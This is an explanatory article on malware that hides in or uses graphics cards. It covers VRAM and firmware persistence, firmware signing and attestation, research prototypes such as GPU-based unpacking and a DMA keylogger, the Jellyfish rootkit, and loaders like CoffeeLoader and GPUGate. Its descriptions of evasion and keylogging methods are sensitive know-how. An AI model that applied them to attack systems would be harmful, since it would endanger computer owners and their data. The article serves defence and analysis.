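# GPU-resident malware, rootkits and video BIOS tampering

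## Where can code live in a graphics card, and how long does it last there?

A graphics card is an expansion board with its own processor, memory, flash chip and start-up software. The processor, a graphics processing unit (GPU), has hundreds or thousands of simple cores that apply the same arithmetic to many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and people now also use them for scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and artificial intelligence. The GPU also contains several small control processors that manage power, start-up and security. Any part of the card that stores or runs instructions could in principle hold malicious ones, and security tools mostly look elsewhere. McAfee Labs (2015) pointed out that almost all malware runs from main memory on the computer's main processor (the CPU), and that toolmakers have built their defensive and forensic products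 on that assumption.

News reports tend to use "GPU malware" for three different things. The most common is malware that runs computations on a GPU because the card is fast. Trojans that mine Bitcoin on their victims' cards had been in circulation for at least four years when McAfee Labs wrote. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which someone hid a miner in the software of ESEA, a video-game service, and the miner overheated and damaged users' machines. Such a miner does not need to be hidden on the card. Its program file is stored on the disk, where antivirus software can find it.

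Malware that hides in a GPU is rarer. It moves code or data onto the card so that an examiner who looks only at main memory will miss it. Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani described four techniques for doing this and studied them on a family of Intel GPUs. Some cases required examining the GPU's own memory. Jellyfish, a proof-of-concept rootkit from 2015, is another example of this kind of malware.

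Firmware tampering means altering the software that starts and manages the card. It need not involve malware or any computing on the GPU. Cryptocurrency miners, for example, have rewritten the firmware of their own cards to earn more from them. But firmware is also the only place on the card where an intruder's code might survive a reinstall of the operating system.

### From an application to the GPU

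*Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the GPU as a processor under the complete control of a driver, which is privileged software that runs on the CPU. To use the GPU, an application gives the driver a GPU kernel, a small program for the card to run (unrelated to the operating-system kernel). It does this through a programming interface, usually NVIDIA's CUDA or the cross-vendor OpenCL.

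NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes how code reaches the card. A developer writes the GPU kernel in a language such as C++. A compiler translates it first into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised GPU, and then into binary code for a particular chip. The application file can carry both forms alongside its ordinary CPU code. At run time, the driver copies the best binary for the installed card from main memory into the card's memory, and the GPU executes it. If the file holds only PTX, the driver first compiles it into binary and caches the result for the next run.

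Any ordinary process can start a GPU kernel without special rights. Zhu and colleagues explain that every GPU kernel has a parent process on the CPU, and that when the parent ends, the driver stops the kernel and takes back its memory. Malicious GPU code therefore has to arrive through the host computer, where a scanner has a chance, though perhaps a slim one, of seeing it. Mittal and colleagues noted that GPU binaries use a closed assembly language that the antivirus tools of the time could not inspect, and that a program can deliver its GPU code in encrypted form and unpack it on the GPU.

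### VRAM, DMA and the IOMMU

The memory on the card, called VRAM, holds both the GPU kernel's instructions and its data. It is physically separate from the computer's main memory and exchanges data with it over the PCIe bus. VRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, but they may remain until then even if a program releases the memory, because releasing memory does not itself erase it.

Copying everything through the CPU would be slow, so the card can also read and write main memory by itself, which is called direct memory access (DMA). An application asks the driver to make some of its own memory visible to its GPU kernel, and the driver checks once, in software, that the application has a right to that memory. After that the GPU reads and writes freely, bypassing the memory-protection hardware that restricts ordinary programs on the CPU. An attacker who can corrupt the driver's check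 can therefore point a GPU kernel at memory belonging to another program or to the operating system, and Zhu and colleagues built a working attack this way.

The IOMMU, a piece of hardware between the devices and main memory, defends against this. It keeps a table of the memory pages each device may reach and blocks any other access, so that devices "behave within the boundaries they've been allotted", in the words of the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page.

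How much protection an IOMMU gives depends on the operating system. Zhu and colleagues found that several major Linux distributions of the period, including Ubuntu 15.04 and CentOS 7, shipped with Intel's IOMMU switched off, partly for speed and partly because direct transfers between NVIDIA cards did not work with it on. Even when it was on, erasing a permission from its table did not always end access immediately, because an IOMMU caches the permissions it has recently looked up. Under one configuration, an entry that the researchers had planted and then erased stayed usable in the cache for over a day on an idle machine, though heavy network traffic pushed it out much sooner. These results are almost ten years old and depend on an attacker who can already load code into the operating system's kernel, so they do not describe a typical machine today. They do show that an IOMMU can't be assumed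 to protect a machine until someone has checked its configuration.

### Firmware in flash and firmware on the disk

Firmware is the software that a device's own processors run, and a modern graphics card gets it from two places. The details here are for NVIDIA cards, because the company's recent chips have the fullest public description. AMD cards also keep a video BIOS in flash, but their processors and the names for them are different.

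The first place is the flash chip on the card, which holds the video BIOS (VBIOS). For the GA102, a chip from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation, the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page lists four images stored one after another. Two of them, a traditional PC BIOS image and one containing a display driver for UEFI (the modern replacement for the BIOS), make up the option ROM. The host CPU runs the option ROM while the computer starts, so that the screen works before the operating system has loaded. The other two images hold secure firmware for the control processors inside the GPU. Malicious code in the option ROM would therefore run on the host's CPU with access to the host's memory, while malicious code in the other two images would run inside the card.

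Most of those control processors use a design that NVIDIA calls Falcon. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page describes them as small microcontrollers, several to a GPU, each with separate memories for instructions and data. They include a security engine, a power-management unit and the GPU System Processor (GSP). Each has a small DMA engine that can access both VRAM and main memory, subject to a protection unit inside the Falcon. This access would make a control processor valuable to an attacker. CUDA and OpenCL do not expose these processors, so an application cannot ordinarily see what they run.

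Firmware stored in a graphics card's flash runs early in startup. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* page, when an Ampere card comes out of reset, the GSP runs secure firmware from the flash, which then starts another program on the power-management unit. That program sets the VRAM timing, turns on power in the right order, configures the clocks and manages temperature. Most of the GPU is unusable until the program finishes, so the driver has to wait for a signal. The same sequence runs again when the computer wakes from suspend.

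The second source is the host's disk. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that the firmware for the GSP's everyday work comes as files in the driver package, which on Linux sit in an ordinary system directory, and that the driver uses them by default on every generation since Turing (2018). The files contain a lot of code. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported on one delivery of them and described the driver as split between a part on the host CPU and a part on the GSP. The card keeps no permanent copy of the firmware, so the driver sends it again at each start.

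On an Ampere card, the GSP first runs code from flash and later runs code from disk, so knowing that an attacker has got code onto the GSP is not enough to determine how long it will stay there.

Cards can store settings as well as code. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* page, which covers the Hopper and Blackwell generations, describes a store called InfoROM that holds settings applied at later boots. These include whether memory error correction is on and whether the card runs in confidential-computing mode. A changed setting would also survive a reboot, although it is not an implant.

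### What survives what

Persistence is the ability of malicious code to survive a given event, so the word means little unless the event is named. A warm reboot restarts the computer without cutting the power, while a cold or hard reboot cuts it first. The table shows whether code in each of three hiding places survives each of five events.

| Event | VRAM | Driver-loaded firmware | Flash (VBIOS) |
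|---|---|---|---|
| The process that started the code exits | GPU kernel stops; leftover data may remain | Keeps running | Survives |
| Warm reboot | Code stops; leftover data may remain on some cards | Driver loads a fresh copy; an altered file on disk returns if it passes the signature check | Survives |
| Power loss | Everything goes | Running copy goes; an altered file on disk returns as above | Survives |
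| Reinstallation of the operating system | Code stops; data as for a warm reboot or power loss | Goes, provided the installer replaces the driver's files | Survives |
| Move to another machine | Everything goes | Stays behind on the old machine's disk | Travels with the card |

The best evidence for the VRAM column comes from Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*. In 2014 they wrote recognisable strings into the memory of NVIDIA cards and tested what would erase them. On a card without error correction, the strings survived a change of user, a warm reboot and a GPU reset, but not a hard reboot.

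On a second card, with error correction on, loading the driver wiped the memory, so a warm reboot cleared it too. The wipe was a side effect of preparing the error-correction bits, not a security measure. One user could still read what another had left if error correction was off or if a setting kept the driver loaded between jobs. With error correction off, the researchers also recovered data from a destroyed virtual machine by starting a new one on the same card. This worked under both virtualisation systems they tried.

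AMD cards behaved in much the same way. hsmr's *The Palinopsia Bug* reports reading old screen images from VRAM after a reboot on at least three of four laptops. In one trial, hsmr opened a document in Windows on a machine with an ATI Radeon card, rebooted into Linux, and recovered readable fragments of it.

These tests used old cards, and newer drivers may well clear more. They also measured only whether data remained, not whether code kept running. After a reboot, no GPU kernel runs until a CPU process starts one, so bytes left in VRAM do nothing until a program on the host reads them. Intel researchers raised this objection when Jellyfish appeared. Softpedia quoted them as saying that "persistent" described data storage and not executing code, and that some malicious code would also have to persist outside the GPU. SecurityWeek reported Jellyfish's developers as saying that the code stays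 in GPU memory even after a shutdown. The hard-reboot results of Maurice and colleagues contradict that for the cards they tested. The project's own notes, as McAfee Labs listed them, described only survival across warm reboots.

The flash column is based on reasoning, not an experiment. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, an operating-system installer normally has no reason to write to it, and the chip is part of the card. The column does not show whether the card would run altered firmware that survived the events in the table.

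The access an attacker needs increases from left to right. An ordinary user account is enough to place a GPU kernel in VRAM. Reading all of VRAM by bypassing the driver required administrator rights in Maurice and colleagues' experiments, and using the GPU to read other programs' memory required the ability to load a module into the operating system's kernel.

Replacing driver-loaded firmware requires the same high privileges, though perhaps only briefly. In the attack that Zhu and colleagues built, the intruder loads altered code onto a control processor, gives up the special rights, and continues from an unprivileged account. Changing the firmware in flash requires either administrator rights and a writing tool that the card accepts, or physical access to the chip. Anyone who handles the card before its owner does could have that access. Both kinds of firmware are harder to replace on a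 card that enforces signatures.

### Signing, secure boot, measured boot and attestation

Firmware signing starts from a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer can calculate from a file of any length. Suppose a card's entire firmware were the five bytes that spell "hello". The hash function SHA-256 turns them into a number that begins, in hexadecimal, with 2cf24dba. If one byte changes, so that the word reads "Hello", the number begins with 185f8db3, and the remaining 56 digits look nothing like the old ones either. The vendor calculates the hash of the finished firmware, signs it with a private key and attaches the signature. The device recalculates the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and refuses the firmware if the test fails. To get past this check, an attacker needs the private key, a flaw in the checking code, or genuine signed firmware that serves the purpose.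 The last option is possible because a valid signature establishes only where firmware came from, so an old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature.

Secure boot applies the same test to a whole start-up sequence, with each stage verifying the next before running it. No earlier stage can verify the first one, so the manufacturer builds it into the chip as read-only memory (ROM). On an Ampere card, this boot ROM verifies a program that runs at the highest privilege level, which NVIDIA calls heavy-secure, and that program verifies the firmware that the GSP will run. Hopper and Blackwell cards have a dedicated security processor that starts from its own ROM as soon as the card receives power. The driver gives this processor the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature, and the processor runs the firmware only if they pass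 its checks. A public key supplied with the firmware doesn't prove by itself that the firmware came from the vendor, so a design like this also needs something fixed in the chip to check the key against, commonly a hash of the vendor's key. Files on the host's disk also go through this chain, so the table lists the return of an altered file as conditional.

Measured boot blocks nothing. As each piece of firmware loads, the stage before it calculates a hash and adds it to a running record, normally by the rule

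new record = H(old record ‖ hash of the new firmware)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. In the toy example "Hello" would run without complaint, but the record would come out different from the one for "hello". Malicious code that starts later can add to the record. It cannot work the record back to the clean value, because the old value is an ingredient of every new one and only a reset starts the record afresh.

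An infected computer cannot reliably check itself, so attestation sends the device's firmware hashes to a verifier, ideally a separate machine. The verifier first sends the device a fresh random number to include in its report, so that an attacker cannot replay a report from before the infection. The device signs the report with a private key held inside the chip, and the verifier compares the hashes with the vendor's list of known good values. Attestation depends on the code that takes the first measurement, because an attacker who controls that code can report any hashes. The report also covers only the firmware that the start-up code measured, as it stood at that moment, so it does not show a GPU kernel that a user launches later.

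## What did Jellyfish and the earlier research prototypes do?

Most of the published research on malicious GPU code concerns GPU kernels, which attestation does not cover. The best-known demonstrations date from 2008 to 2015 and came from the security researcher Arrigo Triulzi, academics in Greece and the United States, and an anonymous group called Team Jellyfish. In the academic prototypes and Jellyfish, the GPU code depended on a program running on the CPU, and the graphics card's firmware was unaltered, but it is less clear whether the same was true of Triulzi's work.

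### Triulzi's network cards and the GPU between them

Triulzi's work began with network cards, which also have their own processors and typically keep their firmware in flash. Edge (2008) wrote on the Linux news site LWN that an attacker who rewrites that firmware can disable the card permanently or take complete control of it. In a posting that Fields quoted on a cryptography mailing list, Triulzi explained how he had used rewritten firmware to get past a firewall.

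A firewall computer usually has one network card facing the internet and another facing the internal network. When a packet arrives, the outer card copies it to main memory, where firewall software running on the CPU inspects it and, if the rules allow, passes it to the inner card. Triulzi's firmware sent packets directly from one card to the other over the PCI bus, the predecessor of PCIe, so they never reached the software. He called this the Jedi Packet Trick. He wrote that it bypassed Check Point's FW-1 and a Linux-based firewall, among others, because none of them checked transfers between PCI devices. He also described a virtual machine escape in which packets from the virtual machine made the host's network card update its firmware, and the new firmware then injected code into the host.

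Thinkst's *The Jedi Packet Trick Takes Over The Deathstar* (2010) briefly summarizes Triulzi's talk at the CanSecWest security conference, which described an attack that used a graphics card. The target was a theoretical firewall with two Broadcom network cards and an NVIDIA GPU. Triulzi took over the outer network card through a remote firmware-update function, which he guessed was left over from factory testing. From there he installed SSH, the standard remote-login software, on the GPU over the PCI bus. He then took over the inner network card and could capture, redirect and alter traffic without the operating system detecting it.

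Other researchers' work supports the part about network cards. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, called Triulzi's 2008 talk on the subject a must-read and presented a network-card vulnerability that its staff had discovered. It said an attacker could, among other things, read and write the host's main memory from such a card. In *Closer to metal*, Delugré (2011) reverse-engineered the firmware of a Broadcom card and developed a replacement for it.

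Much less evidence supports the part about the GPU. Delugré gives the title of the 2008 talk as "A SSH server in your NIC" (network card), whereas Thinkst places SSH on the video card. Thinkst does not explain which of the GPU's processors ran the software, what started it, or whether Triulzi changed anything in the video card's flash. If the code was only in VRAM, cutting the power would have erased it, but the altered firmware on the network card would have survived and could perhaps have reinstalled the GPU code. In that case, inspecting the video card's flash would have revealed nothing wrong.

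### Using the GPU to disguise CPU malware

In *GPU-Assisted Malware* (2010), Vasiliadis, Polychronakis and Ioannidis described two ways to use a GPU to disguise malware that still did its harmful work on the CPU.

The first builds on packing, a common way to evade antivirus scanners. Many scanners search files for byte sequences found in known malware. To defeat this, a malware author can encrypt the malicious code and attach a small routine that decrypts, or unpacks, it when the program runs. The scanner then has to recognise the unpacking routine or undo the encryption. Vasiliadis and colleagues moved the unpacking routine to the GPU.

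Their prototype used a simple encryption method based on XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose one byte of the malicious program is 01001000 and the key is 01011010. XOR turns the byte into 00010010, and applying the same key again restores 01001000.

When someone opens the infected file, its CPU code sets aside a region of main memory that the GPU can also reach, copies the encrypted bytes there and starts a GPU kernel that decrypts them in place. The CPU then runs the result. The file therefore exposes only the few CPU instructions that copy the data and start the GPU. The malware needs no administrator rights, and its author can build the CUDA library into the same file, so a machine with a suitable card and driver needs nothing else installed.

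The researchers expected this to defeat several analysis tools of the period. PolyUnpack recovered packed code by following a program one CPU instruction at a time and could not follow instructions on a GPU. Renovo ran suspicious programs in a virtual machine, where the simulated graphics card did not support CUDA, so the malware would not run. The researchers also suggested that malware authors could choose encryption so demanding that a CPU would take far too long to undo it.

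Their prototype did not test that last idea, because XOR is one of the fastest operations a CPU can perform. The virtual-machine problem was partly temporary, since Maurice and colleagues were running GPU programs inside virtual machines by 2014. Vasiliadis and colleagues acknowledged a more basic weakness of unpacking on the GPU, which is that the decrypted program ends up in main memory, where an analyst can copy it or a scanner can find it.

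Their second prototype reduced this exposure through run-time polymorphism, in which a program keeps changing its form in memory. They divided the malware into its functions and encrypted each with a different key. The GPU decrypts a function just before the CPU runs it, then encrypts it again with a new random key just before it finishes. An analyst who copies main memory at any moment should find only the running function, and any others waiting for it to finish, decrypted. If a function has run since the last copy, its encrypted form will also look different because its key has changed.

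The GPU keeps those keys in its own memory, which Vasiliadis and colleagues described as inaccessible from the CPU. This holds for an ordinary program using CUDA, but less so for an investigator with administrator rights, because Maurice and colleagues later read VRAM by bypassing the driver. Vasiliadis and colleagues accepted that a determined analyst could still recover the whole program, though they expected this to be slow and difficult.

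The paper reports that both prototypes worked on existing graphics hardware, but it gives no timings and no results against a named antivirus product. How well they would have evaded the scanners of 2010, and how much they would have slowed a program, is therefore unknown. The slowdown could be considerable for the second prototype, which passes control between the CPU and GPU at every function call.

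Vasiliadis and colleagues also considered malware that would run only on the GPU, with no CPU process. They thought this unrealistic on the hardware of the time, because a GPU could run only one task at once. A malicious GPU kernel that never stopped would keep the card from drawing the screen, so the user would see the display freeze.

### The 2013 keylogger

Ordinary keyloggers record what a person types by either asking the operating system which keys are down or inserting their own code into its keyboard functions, and security tools look for both. In *You Can Type, but You Can't Hide* (2013), Ladakis, Koromilas and three colleagues described a keylogger they had built that avoided both methods by using a GPU kernel to read keystrokes directly from the part of main memory where the Linux keyboard driver stores them. Three of the five researchers had also written the 2010 paper.

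The driver for a USB keyboard stores keystrokes in an eight-byte buffer. The first byte records modifier keys such as Shift and Ctrl, the second is reserved, and the other six record up to six more keys. The driver writes a key's code to the buffer when the user presses the key and replaces it with zero when the user releases it. A program that reads the buffer often enough can reconstruct everything the user types.

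The buffer is hard to find because Linux does not make its address available to other software, and the address changes whenever the computer restarts or the user reconnects the keyboard. An ordinary program cannot search the operating system's memory, so the researchers used a kernel module, an add-on that runs with the operating system's privileges. The module scanned memory for the records Linux keeps for USB devices. It looked for one whose product name suggested a keyboard, whose buffer was eight bytes long, and whose contents made sense as keystrokes.

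On a 32-bit system, where the kernel uses at most 1 GB of address space, the search took about 3.2 seconds in the worst case. The researchers expected the time to grow in proportion to memory size on 64-bit systems. At the same speed, searching 64 GB would take nearly three and a half minutes.

The GPU also needed permission to read the buffer. CUDA normally lets a GPU kernel access only memory that belongs to its parent process on the CPU. The researchers' parent process, the controller, first requested an empty page of memory. The kernel module then changed the controller's page table, which records where each of the process's pages is in physical memory, so that the entry for the empty page pointed to the page containing the keyboard buffer. CUDA treated that page as the controller's own and allowed the GPU to read it by DMA.

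The controller then released the page so that a security tool examining the controller's page table would find nothing suspicious. The GPU could still read the buffer because it already had the physical address. The prototype removed the kernel module, which it no longer needed.

The keylogger therefore needed operating-system privileges only briefly, but needed them again after each restart because the buffer would be at a new address. The paper does not discuss whether an IOMMU would have prevented the attack. It might not have, since an IOMMU allows transfers the driver requests, and the driver would have registered this page as legitimate memory.

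Ladakis and colleagues could not leave a GPU kernel running continuously because the GPU could not interrupt it to draw the screen, the same limitation that ruled out GPU-only malware in 2010. Instead, every 90 milliseconds, the controller started a very short GPU kernel that read the buffer and stopped. The researchers chose this interval because fast typists hold each key down for about 100 milliseconds, so less frequent readings might have missed keystrokes, while more frequent ones would have used more processing time.

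The researchers tested the keylogger on a desktop with a two-core Intel processor, using NVIDIA cards that included the low-end GT630 and the high-end GTX480. With a reading every 90 milliseconds, it used about 0.1% of the CPU's time. Each reading took the GPU about 0.005 milliseconds. The paper gives the GPU load as 0.00005%, but 0.005 divided by 90 is about 0.00006, or 0.006%, so the printed figure may be a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake. Either load is far too small for a user to notice.

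The GPU converted the keystrokes to text and stored them in VRAM. It also searched the text for credit-card numbers, which the researchers reported took less than a millisecond even for several megabytes. They did not describe sending the stolen text anywhere. An attacker would have needed to get it out of the machine, most simply through the host's network connection, which security software could have monitored.

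The keylogger's most obvious weakness was its controller, which had to keep running on the CPU for the keylogger to record keystrokes. The controller was smaller than 4 KB, though, and Ladakis and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could hide it inside a harmless process.

### What Team Jellyfish released

In May 2015, Team Jellyfish published a rootkit called Jellyfish and a keylogger called Demon on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Windows program called WIN_JELLY soon followed. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. In response to wide press coverage, the developers added a warning to the Jellyfish page. Help Net Security's *GPU-based malware is real, say developers of PoC rootkit and keylogger* quotes them as saying that Jellyfish was "not complete" and that they were "still circling around ideas and pseudo code". Pseudo code is an informal outline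 of a program that a computer cannot run. They apologised to anyone disappointed by a buggy beta and said they had wanted to make people aware of GPU malware.

Paganini (2015) reproduced the developers' original notes on Jellyfish in *GPU-based malware, the evolution of rootkits and keyloggers*. The developers described it as a "userland" rootkit, meaning it ran as ordinary software and not inside the operating system's kernel. They wrote that it used OpenCL on the GPU and LD_PRELOAD, a technique taken from an older Linux rootkit called Jynx, on the CPU.

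LD_PRELOAD is a setting that makes Linux load a chosen library of functions before the standard ones. Programmers use it for tasks such as debugging. A rootkit can use it to replace the function that lists the files in a folder with a version that hides the intruder's files from any program that calls it. The technique runs entirely on the CPU and is still in use. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* lists it among the capabilities of VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that became publicly known in January 2026.

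The technique that made Jellyfish a rootkit did not depend on the GPU. The developers presented the graphics card mainly as a place to store data and perform fast calculations such as XOR. They also listed a planned feature that would keep data in the GPU until a server sent a special network message. The code required OpenCL drivers and an AMD or NVIDIA card, although the developers noted that AMD's development kit also supported Intel hardware.

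Demon was the group's attempt to follow the 2013 keylogger paper, though Help Net Security reported that the group had no connection with its authors. According to the project notes reproduced in McAfee Labs' August 2015 report, a kernel module on the CPU found the keyboard buffer and then deleted itself. According to the same notes, the buffer would also be stored in an ordinary file, which OpenCL code would copy to the GPU and then delete. Ladakis and colleagues' 2013 design used no such file because the GPU read the buffer directly. If Demon worked as its notes describe, the file left an extra trace on the host, at least for a while.

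Team Jellyfish called WIN_JELLY a remote access tool, a type of malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. The notes for *WIN_JELLY* describe storing executable code in the GPU and making it available to an ordinary program after a reboot, but they do not describe any remote-control functions. They explain that the group used the word "trojan" because of what the concept could do. Users were meant to supply the code to be hidden. The program required Windows, an NVIDIA card and CUDA. CIO's *GPU malware can also affect Windows PCs, possibly Macs* described the released code as incomplete and buggy by design and noted that the CUDA requirement would limit its spread, because many users did not have CUDA.

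The group also announced a Mac version and a detection tool called JellyScan. The page for a surviving copy of Team Jellyfish's *MAC_JELLY* labels it a proof-of-concept GPU rootkit for Mac OS X but does not explain what the program does. The developers' notes on the three released programs list features and requirements but no test results, so they are evidence of what the developers intended but only weak evidence that every feature worked.

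### Did the claims hold up?

McAfee Labs, then part of Intel, asked Intel's graphics engineers to help assess Team Jellyfish's claims. The engineers specialised in OpenCL and Intel's integrated GPUs, but McAfee Labs said most of their conclusions also applied to discrete graphics cards and CUDA. The assessment explains how GPUs and operating systems work but reports no experiments, and McAfee sold the kind of security software it recommends. Even so, the assessment's main points agree with what the academic prototypes had needed to work.

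Team Jellyfish claimed that GPU malware could spy on the host's main memory by DMA. The 2013 keylogger had already done this, but only after a kernel module had changed a page table. McAfee Labs said more generally that reaching the operating system's memory from the GPU requires the operating system's privileges. So if Jellyfish was purely a userland rootkit, it could not have read arbitrary main memory. To do that, it would have needed a privileged component like Demon's, which an attacker would have had to get past the operating system's defences.

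Another claim was that malware could delete its files from the host once its code was on the GPU. McAfee Labs agreed that the files could be deleted, including the kernel driver that had mapped the memory. Removing the parent process as well causes problems. Windows resets the graphics card if a GPU task doesn't respond within a set time, two seconds by default. An attacker can change that limit, but Microsoft advises doing so only for testing and debugging, so security software can treat the change as suspicious. A long-running GPU task also freezes the screen, on Windows and on other operating systems. To avoid these problems, the malware has to keep at least a small program running on the CPU, as Ladakis and colleagues did.

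McAfee Labs noted an exception for machines with several GPUs or no screen, where a user might not notice a problem. This exception matters more now than it did for the desktop computers of 2015, because servers that use GPUs only for computing often have several GPUs and no screen. A frozen display would give no warning on those servers, although the malware would still need a way to start and other signs might reveal it.

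The claim about surviving a reboot applied, at best, to data left in VRAM, not to running code. McAfee Labs explained that WIN_JELLY's method would need a program on the host that started with the computer, retrieved the stored code from VRAM and made it available to the CPU. This loader would also have to survive the reboot, normally as a file on the disk. Keeping the rest of the malware in VRAM could still help an attacker, because an investigator who examined the disk would find only the small loader. But the attacker would lose the code in VRAM whenever someone switched the computer off or the driver cleared the memory as it loaded.

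Team Jellyfish was more accurate about the lack of analysis tools. McAfee Labs agreed that very few tools existed for investigating GPU malware, though there were several for debugging GPU programs and measuring their performance. Ladakis and colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that NVIDIA's debugger could attach to a running process and inspect the state of the GPU, but that an attacker could make this harder by removing the labels that help a programmer follow the code. Albabtain later studied the Windows program in a forensic project at Purdue University, *Artifacts of WIN_JELLY Malware using GPU Forensics*.

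Much of the evidence of this malware is on the host, so a scanner without GPU tools can still look for the LD_PRELOAD library, a privileged kernel module, a process that repeatedly starts GPU kernels, or a changed Windows timeout. McAfee Labs concluded that moving code to the GPU gave security software less to detect but did not remove every trace. It compared GPU malware to the Windows kernel rootkits of about ten years earlier, which had also needed high privileges and been hard to analyse. Microsoft had since added protections such as requiring signed drivers, and many of these would also obstruct GPU malware that depended on the Windows kernel.

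The comparison is reasonable for malware that needs to read protected memory, but less reassuring for the methods Vasiliadis and colleagues described in 2010. Those methods worked from an ordinary user account, so stricter driver rules would not have stopped them, although security software could still find the decrypted code when it appeared in main memory.

Team Jellyfish's published notes don't describe changing the VBIOS or any other firmware. Jellyfish relied on a library on the host, Demon on a kernel module, and WIN_JELLY on data left in VRAM. The owner of an infected computer could therefore have removed all three by powering it off and reinstalling the operating system from a clean copy, without replacing or reflashing the graphics card.

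## How has criminal malware used the GPU?

On 8 August 2021, six years after Team Jellyfish published its code, an anonymous user of a hacker forum offered to sell a tool that would hide malicious code in VRAM and run it from there. The post only outlined the method. According to TechSpot, the seller said the tool needed Windows and OpenCL 2.0 or later, and that it worked on AMD's Radeon RX 5700, Intel's UHD 620 and 630 integrated graphics, NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 1650, and an NVIDIA chip the seller called the GTX 740M. On 25 August the seller announced that someone had bought the tool, but didn't give the buyer or the price.

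When another forum member brought up Jellyfish, the seller denied any connection and said the new method did not map code back to an ordinary program on the CPU. That would distinguish it from WIN_JELLY, but it also makes the claim harder to believe. GPU cores cannot execute a Windows program's instructions, and a GPU kernel cannot open a file or a network connection on its own, so the malware would still need code on the CPU to use the results of its calculations.

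The closest thing to confirmation was a tweet on 29 August from vx-underground, which maintains a public collection of malware. The group said the code let the GPU execute binaries in its own memory, and promised a demonstration soon. Taken literally, this is what every OpenCL program does, so the tweet did not settle whether the tool could do anything new.

Tom's Hardware's *Cyberhack Hides Malicious Code in Your Graphics Card's VRAM* noted that few details were available, while TweakTown said the malware was already in the wild, based only on the seller's announcement. Even if the sale was genuine, it doesn't show that the tool was used against anyone.

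Analysts have since examined several pieces of malware that criminals used on victims. These used the graphics card for a much simpler purpose, to avoid running on security companies' test machines.

### Armoury and CoffeeLoader

Security companies run suspicious files in sandboxes, disposable computers (usually virtual machines) where monitoring software records what a file does. A sandbox often has no real graphics card or working OpenCL driver, so malware that needs them may do nothing suspicious there.

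In March 2025, Zscaler's *CoffeeLoader* described malware with such a requirement. CoffeeLoader, which dates from around September 2024, is a loader, a program that downloads and runs other malware. A packer that Zscaler named Armoury protects it. The packer's file poses as part of ASUS's Armoury Crate utility, but malicious code replaces the contents of some of the utility's functions.

When one of those functions runs, the code decrypts itself and combines two 32-byte strings stored in the file to produce a key. It passes the key and a block of encrypted data to a one-line OpenCL kernel, and the GPU XORs each byte of the data with a byte of the key, repeating the key as needed. The CPU then runs the result, which decrypts and starts the underlying malware. This is essentially the unpacking method that Vasiliadis and colleagues demonstrated in 2010. Zscaler thought the code's author had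 probably adapted an open-source proof of concept.

Using the GPU does not make the key more secret, because anyone who has the file has both of the strings that produce it. It helps the attacker because the malware cannot unpack itself where OpenCL has no device to use, much as the 2010 researchers expected.

The Chinese security company Antiy analysed the same packer separately. Its *Comprehensive Analysis of ArmouryLoader* describes an eight-stage process in which only the third stage uses OpenCL. Antiy also found that the malware would run on a machine with either a GPU or a 32-bit CPU. The packer does not strictly need a GPU because OpenCL can also run its kernels on ordinary processors.

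Some antivirus products detected the file despite its OpenCL step. Antiy's sample first reached VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products, on 12 September 2024, and Antiy recorded that 33 of 72 products had flagged it. That count does not show how many flagged it on the first day, when evasion matters most to an attacker.

Some versions are not set up to survive a reboot. The others copy the malware to a folder on the disk, hide the file, change its permissions so that the user cannot easily delete it, and create a Windows scheduled task that starts it again. The task runs whenever the user logs on if the malware has administrator rights, and otherwise every 30 minutes, or every 10 in newer versions. Zscaler treats this code as part of CoffeeLoader and Antiy treats it as the fifth stage of the packer, but both report the same task name, AsusUpdateServiceUA, so they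 are almost certainly describing the same code. Neither company describes anything that remains on the graphics card.

CoffeeLoader's main defence against memory scanners also runs on the CPU, not the GPU. Before it sleeps between tasks, for 30 minutes by default, the malware uses an encryption function built into Windows to encrypt its own code and data in main memory with a new random key. It decrypts them when it wakes. The 2010 researchers got a similar result by using a GPU to keep most of a program encrypted in memory.

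Criminals are still using the loader. Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reported in November on a new version that spreads through an old worm whose infrastructure police seized in 2019. This new version is not evidence that the OpenCL step is still in use, because the packer and the loader are separate components. Zscaler also found the packer, Armoury, around another loader, SmokeLoader.

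### GPUGate

Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware*, published in September 2025, describes a campaign against IT workers in Western Europe. The attackers bought a Google ad that appeared above the search results for GitHub Desktop, a program for software developers. The ad led to a page on the real GitHub site, where the attackers had stored a legitimate project's description, altered so that its download links led to a site they controlled.

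The fake installer was about 128 MB and contained 171 executable files, more than 100 of them junk. Arctic Wolf explained the size by noting that the genuine installer is also large, at 160 MB, and that many online sandboxes limit the size of the files they accept. Some sandboxes would therefore have rejected the file before its GPU check could run.

The installer contains a 5,648-byte payload encrypted with AES, a standard cipher that nobody can realistically break by guessing the key. It also contains a 709-byte OpenCL kernel concealed with XOR, which is much weaker. At run time the malware decrypts this kernel and sends it to the GPU together with the name of the graphics device. The kernel counts the characters in the name. If there are at least ten, it returns the key that decrypts the payload. Otherwise it returns a false key. The malware stops if it cannot use OpenCL.

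In this design, both keys are in the text of the kernel, and the GPU only selects one of them. An analyst who removes the XOR layer can read the correct key without a graphics card. Arctic Wolf wrote that the design prevents static analysis, the examination of a file without running it, but its own report includes the decrypted kernel with both keys in it.

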